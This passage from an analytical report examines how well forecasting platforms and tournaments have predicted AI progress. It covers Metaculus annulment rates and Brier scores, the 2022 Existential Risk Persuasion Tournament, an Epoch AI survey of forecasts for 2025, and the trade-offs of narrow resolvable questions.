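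The administrators could fix a faulty question while it is still open, but changing its meaning would penalise people who had forecast sensibly under the old reading. They therefore clarify questions mainly when they are new or when the added detail doesn't change their meaning, and they often let other faulty questions end without an answer.

AI questions are also especially exposed to changes in their data sources. If a source disappears or becomes inadequate, the administrators look for a functional equivalent, unless the criteria forbid it. For a question about METR's time horizons, they would have to decide whether the harder tasks METR introduced in November 2026 are equivalent to the old ones.

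Metaculus also warns against questions that can resolve "yes" but have no clear way to resolve "no". Suppose a question is whether an AI company has secretly trained a model above a certain size. It resolves "yes" if evidence emerges, but if none does, the administrators may have to annul it. Only a "yes" would then be scored, so a forecaster who considers the event 10% likely would do best by forecasting nearly 100%.

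### How many questions reach a verdict?

According to Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, and about 30% of its yes-or-no questions resolve yes. Both figures cover all subjects, not just AI.

The team compared Metaculus's 8% annulment rate with the rate for its own 1,499 machine-written questions. It had checked 100 of these by hand and found three that should have been annulled, one of them because a US government shutdown stopped data collection rather than because of a flaw in the question. Allowing for the small sample, the team estimated an annulment rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. That interval includes Metaculus's 8%, so it is plausible but unproven that the machine-written questions are annulled less often than those by the platform's human writers. The comparison also favors the machine-written questions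 because they were all due to resolve within about three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years and have more time to go wrong.

Other experts rated 149 of the questions without resolving them. They considered 8% ambiguous or flawed and another 17% trivial or uninteresting. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance, so checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours.

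Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI, so their study can't show whether AI questions fail more often. There is less evidence on AI questions alone, and it is less encouraging. An early analysis of 259 AI questions on Metaculus found that at least 68 had resolved, including seven about dates, 16 about quantities and 45 with yes-or-no answers. The person who had written many of the others planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but had not done so 18 months later. If all 40 were really due, about 63% of the questions that should have resolved had done so. Metaculus says that it resolves every question eventually, so the overdue ones were late rather than void.

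A LessWrong commenter guessed that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus, and two-thirds of those on Manifold, are ambiguous enough to move the commenter's own probability by more than ten percentage points. Usually the problem is that a question about a benchmark doesn't specify whether the AI system may search the web, or may make many attempts and submit the most common answer. The commenter estimated that under 5% of questions are contentious on Polymarket, where people bet real money on all kinds of events. Nobody has published a count that would confirm or refute these figures.

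The guess that a third of Metaculus's AI questions are ambiguous is compatible with an annulment rate of 8%, because administrators can resolve an ambiguous question by choosing a reading. If both figures are right, they must resolve at least three-quarters of the ambiguous questions this way. Under the short Brier formula, where higher scores are worse, forecasting on the wrong reading raises a forecaster's score, on average, by the square of the gap between the two readings' probabilities. A gap of 10 percentage points adds 0.01, which hardly matters, but a gap of 50 points adds 0.25, which is the entire score of someone who always says 50%.

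*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) examined why questions fail to resolve. Eight AI models each wrote one subquestion for each of 293 Polymarket questions, and every subquestion had to be settled within a particular 30-day window. An AI resolver reached a verdict on 2,152 of the 2,344 subquestions (92%). The researchers sorted 50 of the failures into three types. The last column below gives an AI forecast that would have the same problem.

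| Why the question failed | Share | Example from the study | A similar AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are missing or too coarse | 50% | A company's revenue on one particular day | The computing power behind a secret training run |
| Nobody can easily observe the answer | 32% | Whether at least two women appear on *Time* covers in a period, since "no" means checking every cover | Whether AI mostly wrote a popular post on a forum |
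| The answer comes at the wrong time | 18% | An official report that appears after the window closes | A December model whose test results appear in January |

The resolver relied on news articles, but a person could have looked up some of the missing figures. This probably inflates the first category. The study covers politics, business and other subjects, so the shares for AI questions could be quite different. Secrecy is a bigger problem in AI than in most of these fields, since companies hold much of the relevant data.

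Some publishers leave annulled questions out of their counts. Metaculus described a tournament for AI forecasting programs as having 348 questions "that were not annulled", which is reasonable when comparing the programs but leaves readers unable to tell how many questions the organisers had to discard.

### Were Metaculus's AI forecasts better than chance?

In 2023 an outside analysis of Metaculus's public record concluded that the community's forecasts on AI were close to random. Yes-or-no questions in the category "artificial intelligence" had a Brier score of 0.237 by the short formula, compared with 0.126 for all subjects and 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

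Metaculus replied that this category held only a small part of its AI questions. It combined four categories and found 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. The community's Brier score on this larger set was 0.207. The review also scored 88 questions about dates and quantities. For these it used a related method that in effect treats every possible threshold as a yes-or-no question about whether the answer falls below it, then averages the Brier scores.

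| Questions | Community's forecast | Metaculus Prediction | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 dates and quantities | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The community forecast is a median weighted toward recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to forecasters with good track records and moved the result away from 50% to correct for excessive caution.

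Metaculus argued that a score of 0.207 is far from chance, because always saying 50% would have scored worse and picking probabilities at random would average 0.33. Neither comparison accounts for the fact that a forecaster who knows nothing about AI can still know that most questions on the platform resolve "no". On the machine-written questions from Bosse and colleagues, 29% resolved "yes", so answering 29% every time would also have scored 0.207.

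Base rates for AI questions support this objection. In the category the critic examined, 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "yes". A constant forecast of 36.5% would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237. In the earlier analysis of 259 AI questions, 11 of the 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen resolved "yes". A constant forecast of 27% would have scored 0.196, compared with the community's 0.203.

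Nobody knew those two rates in advance, so the comparison is a little unfair. But forecasting the platform's general rate of 30% on every question would have scored 0.236 and 0.197, again at least as good as the community on both sets. Metaculus was right that its forecasters beat a coin flip.

The Metaculus Prediction did much better, at 0.182 on the 64 questions and 0.168 in the critic's category. The individual forecasts evidently contained useful information that a simple median lost. But Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and it now appears only in the archive.

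The critic also broke the scores down by how long before the resolution date each forecast stood.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |

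The community's year-ahead AI forecasts were no better than a coin toss. The table's rows cover different questions, because only long-running ones have forecasts from a year earlier. The sample of 13 questions is also very small. Even so, the table suggests that judging a platform by a single average can be misleading. Metaculus's review averaged each forecast over the whole life of the question, including the last days, when the answer is often obvious.

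Sixty-four questions are too few to show how well calibrated the community was. Metaculus simulated the outcomes assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was worse than the actual 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. A perfect forecaster could therefore easily have got this score by chance, and a mediocre one probably could have too.

The community clearly beat its baseline on questions about dates and quantities. But that baseline spreads the probability evenly over a range chosen by the question's author, so it is easy to beat if the range is wide. The early analysis found strong signs of overconfidence. With well-calibrated forecasts, about half of the outcomes should fall in the middle half of the forecast, but only two of 16 did. If the questions were independent, that would happen by chance about once in 500 times. A Metaculus researcher also acknowledged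 that the community had been overconfident on its worst AI questions of this kind.

In the same early analysis, forecasters expected about 17 of the 41 developments to happen, and 11 did. Forecasters at that time seem, if anything, to have overestimated AI progress, although many people assume they have always underestimated it. The evidence is weak because the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated.

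### The 2022 tournament, scored in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to collect forecasts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in these fields. The tournament had 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had resolved, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The next batch falls due in 2030.

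The biggest surprises concerned AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
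| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold medal by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treating each figure as a yes-or-no forecast that AI would do this well gives the experts an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. One broad improvement in language models drove all four results, so a forecaster who missed it would get all four wrong. These errors are therefore closer to one big mistake than to four independent ones.

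The forecasters underestimated progress in software but overestimated it in physical projects such as clean energy, so they were not simply sceptical of new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

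Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The "no change" rule did well because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would have done worse than the forecasters on the AI benchmarks, where they expected some improvement, though too little. A good overall record can therefore hide poor accuracy on a particular subject.

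*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment with the same outcome. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of scores on benchmarks including MATH, and found that superforecasters and AI experts both badly underestimated progress. Sarma and colleagues report that by the second year the AI researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This is good evidence that short-dated questions are valuable, because the researchers could learn from their mistakes within a year.

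### Forecasts made since 2024

Forecasters who closely follow AI predicted benchmark results more accurately a few years later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people answered 11 questions about the end of 2025. Most were junior AI professionals who expected very fast progress, and half of the respondents thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

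| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; the human expert level is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters also predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified that were too high, and *AI 2027* was more accurate than they were on revenue. Overall, their forecasts were good on benchmarks and mixed on effects in the wider world. Epoch AI suggests this is partly because they lacked good data on those effects to extrapolate from.

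Four questions concerned the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. The fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025. Ten of the 11 questions resolved, or 91%. This kind of failure is specific to questions that use a company's own measurements, because the company can stop measuring at any time.

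Even the clear verdicts were somewhat uncertain. After publishing the analysis, Epoch AI raised the OSWorld figure from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks and one company's model, and other models might have scored higher.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts from superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He concluded that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months took six to 18 months, a pace multiplier between 1 and about 0.33.

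| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) at the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | About 3 hours | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
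| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | 2026 |

The last forecast, which the researchers made in December 2024, was the furthest off, by about 28 years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He says this was because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

Todd's method exaggerates the pattern somewhat. He published his review in October 2026, when many of the forecasts had until December to run, and early scoring exposes forecasts that were too low before those that were too high. His own median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies, $225 billion, may well prove too high. He also chose which forecasts to review, including five formal forecasts of his own, two of which missed because they predicted slower progress than occurred.

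These effects are too small to explain the gaps in the table. The mathematics forecasts were off by decades, and a score of 94% against a forecast of 32% would be a miss on any date. Forecasters underestimated what AI could do on tests between 2022 and 2026. They did better on the economy as a whole. Most expected little effect on output or employment by now, and little has appeared.

### What narrow questions miss

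Metaculus suggests asking about the United States' score in a published index of freedom in 2050 rather than when the country will collapse. The index question will have a clear answer, but a country could collapse in ways that the index doesn't capture, or lose points without collapsing. Turning a scenario into forecasting questions involves the same trade-off. "AI progress stalls" becomes a threshold on METR's time horizon, and the scenario's claims about jobs, robots and international tension go untested unless someone writes questions for them too.

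Metaculus keeps pages on the predictions of public figures and links them to related questions, which need not match the predictions exactly. A question that resolves "no" therefore doesn't show that the public figure was wrong, though loose matching is probably the best anyone can do with a vague prediction.

One defence of narrow questions is that a good set of them will add up to a picture of the larger issue. Dai and colleagues roughly tested this by measuring how far the Polymarket price of a main question moved when one of the subquestions they had collected was settled, since a useful answer should change people's minds. The subquestions nearly always resolved, but most moved the price very little. On the researchers' scale, the best model's subquestions averaged 0.016, compared with 0.007 for a moment chosen at random and 0.129 for the most informative moment in hindsight. Only three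 of the eight models did significantly better than random timing.

In another comparison, subquestions resolved "yes" 32% of the time when the main question eventually did and 30% of the time when it didn't, a difference small enough to be chance. This measure is too harsh because a "yes" to some subquestions makes the main event less likely, a problem the price measure doesn't have. Human experts might write better subquestions than the models did, and 30 days is a short time to learn about a slow process.

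Small differences in wording can also change the verdict on a subquestion. Among pairs of subquestions with nearly the same meaning, 24% received different verdicts. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one model's subquestion was whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. Both were clear, but only the first was useful, because the market reacted strongly to the arrests and the charges four days later added almost no new information.

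The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of the main risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, so accuracy on these questions doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The questions may have been too few, or too remote from the long-term risks, to reveal a link.

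Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones due in six to 24 months, with careful records of who gets them right. They say that how to extend such records to distant questions is an open problem. Within that limit, their advice seems sensible, since short-term questions can at least correct errors about the present. Someone who in 2024 expected AI to solve no famous problem until 2054 would have benefited from a few failed one-year forecasts.

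The alternative is to ask the broad question and appoint a judge. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. The question will almost certainly have a clear answer, but, like the LEAP vote, it requires forecasters to predict an opinion. The Five Worlds question on Metaculus is also broad, but forecasters must wait until 2050 for it to resolve. Conditional questions come closer to what policymakers want to know, but they are void if the condition isn't met.

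Cotra's ten predictions for 2026 fall between the two approaches, because they concern tasks that matter outside a test. The prediction about the journal paper is among the closest to what scenario writers want to know, but Planned Obsolescence described it as ambiguous.

| Audit question | Metaculus's AI questions | 2022 tournament | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive? | Yes, for yes-or-no questions | Yes | Yes |
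| Exhaustive? | Yes, unless events break an assumption | Yes | Yes, until OpenAI dropped a category |
| Date and resolver fixed? | Yes, administrators or a named council | Dates to 2100, with Bostrom as judge of AGI | End of 2025, the organisers |
| Probabilities? | Yes | Yes | For four questions, medians for the other seven |
| Resolution rate | About 63% in an early count (about 92% for all subjects) | 38 resolved, next batch due in 2030 | 10 of 11 |
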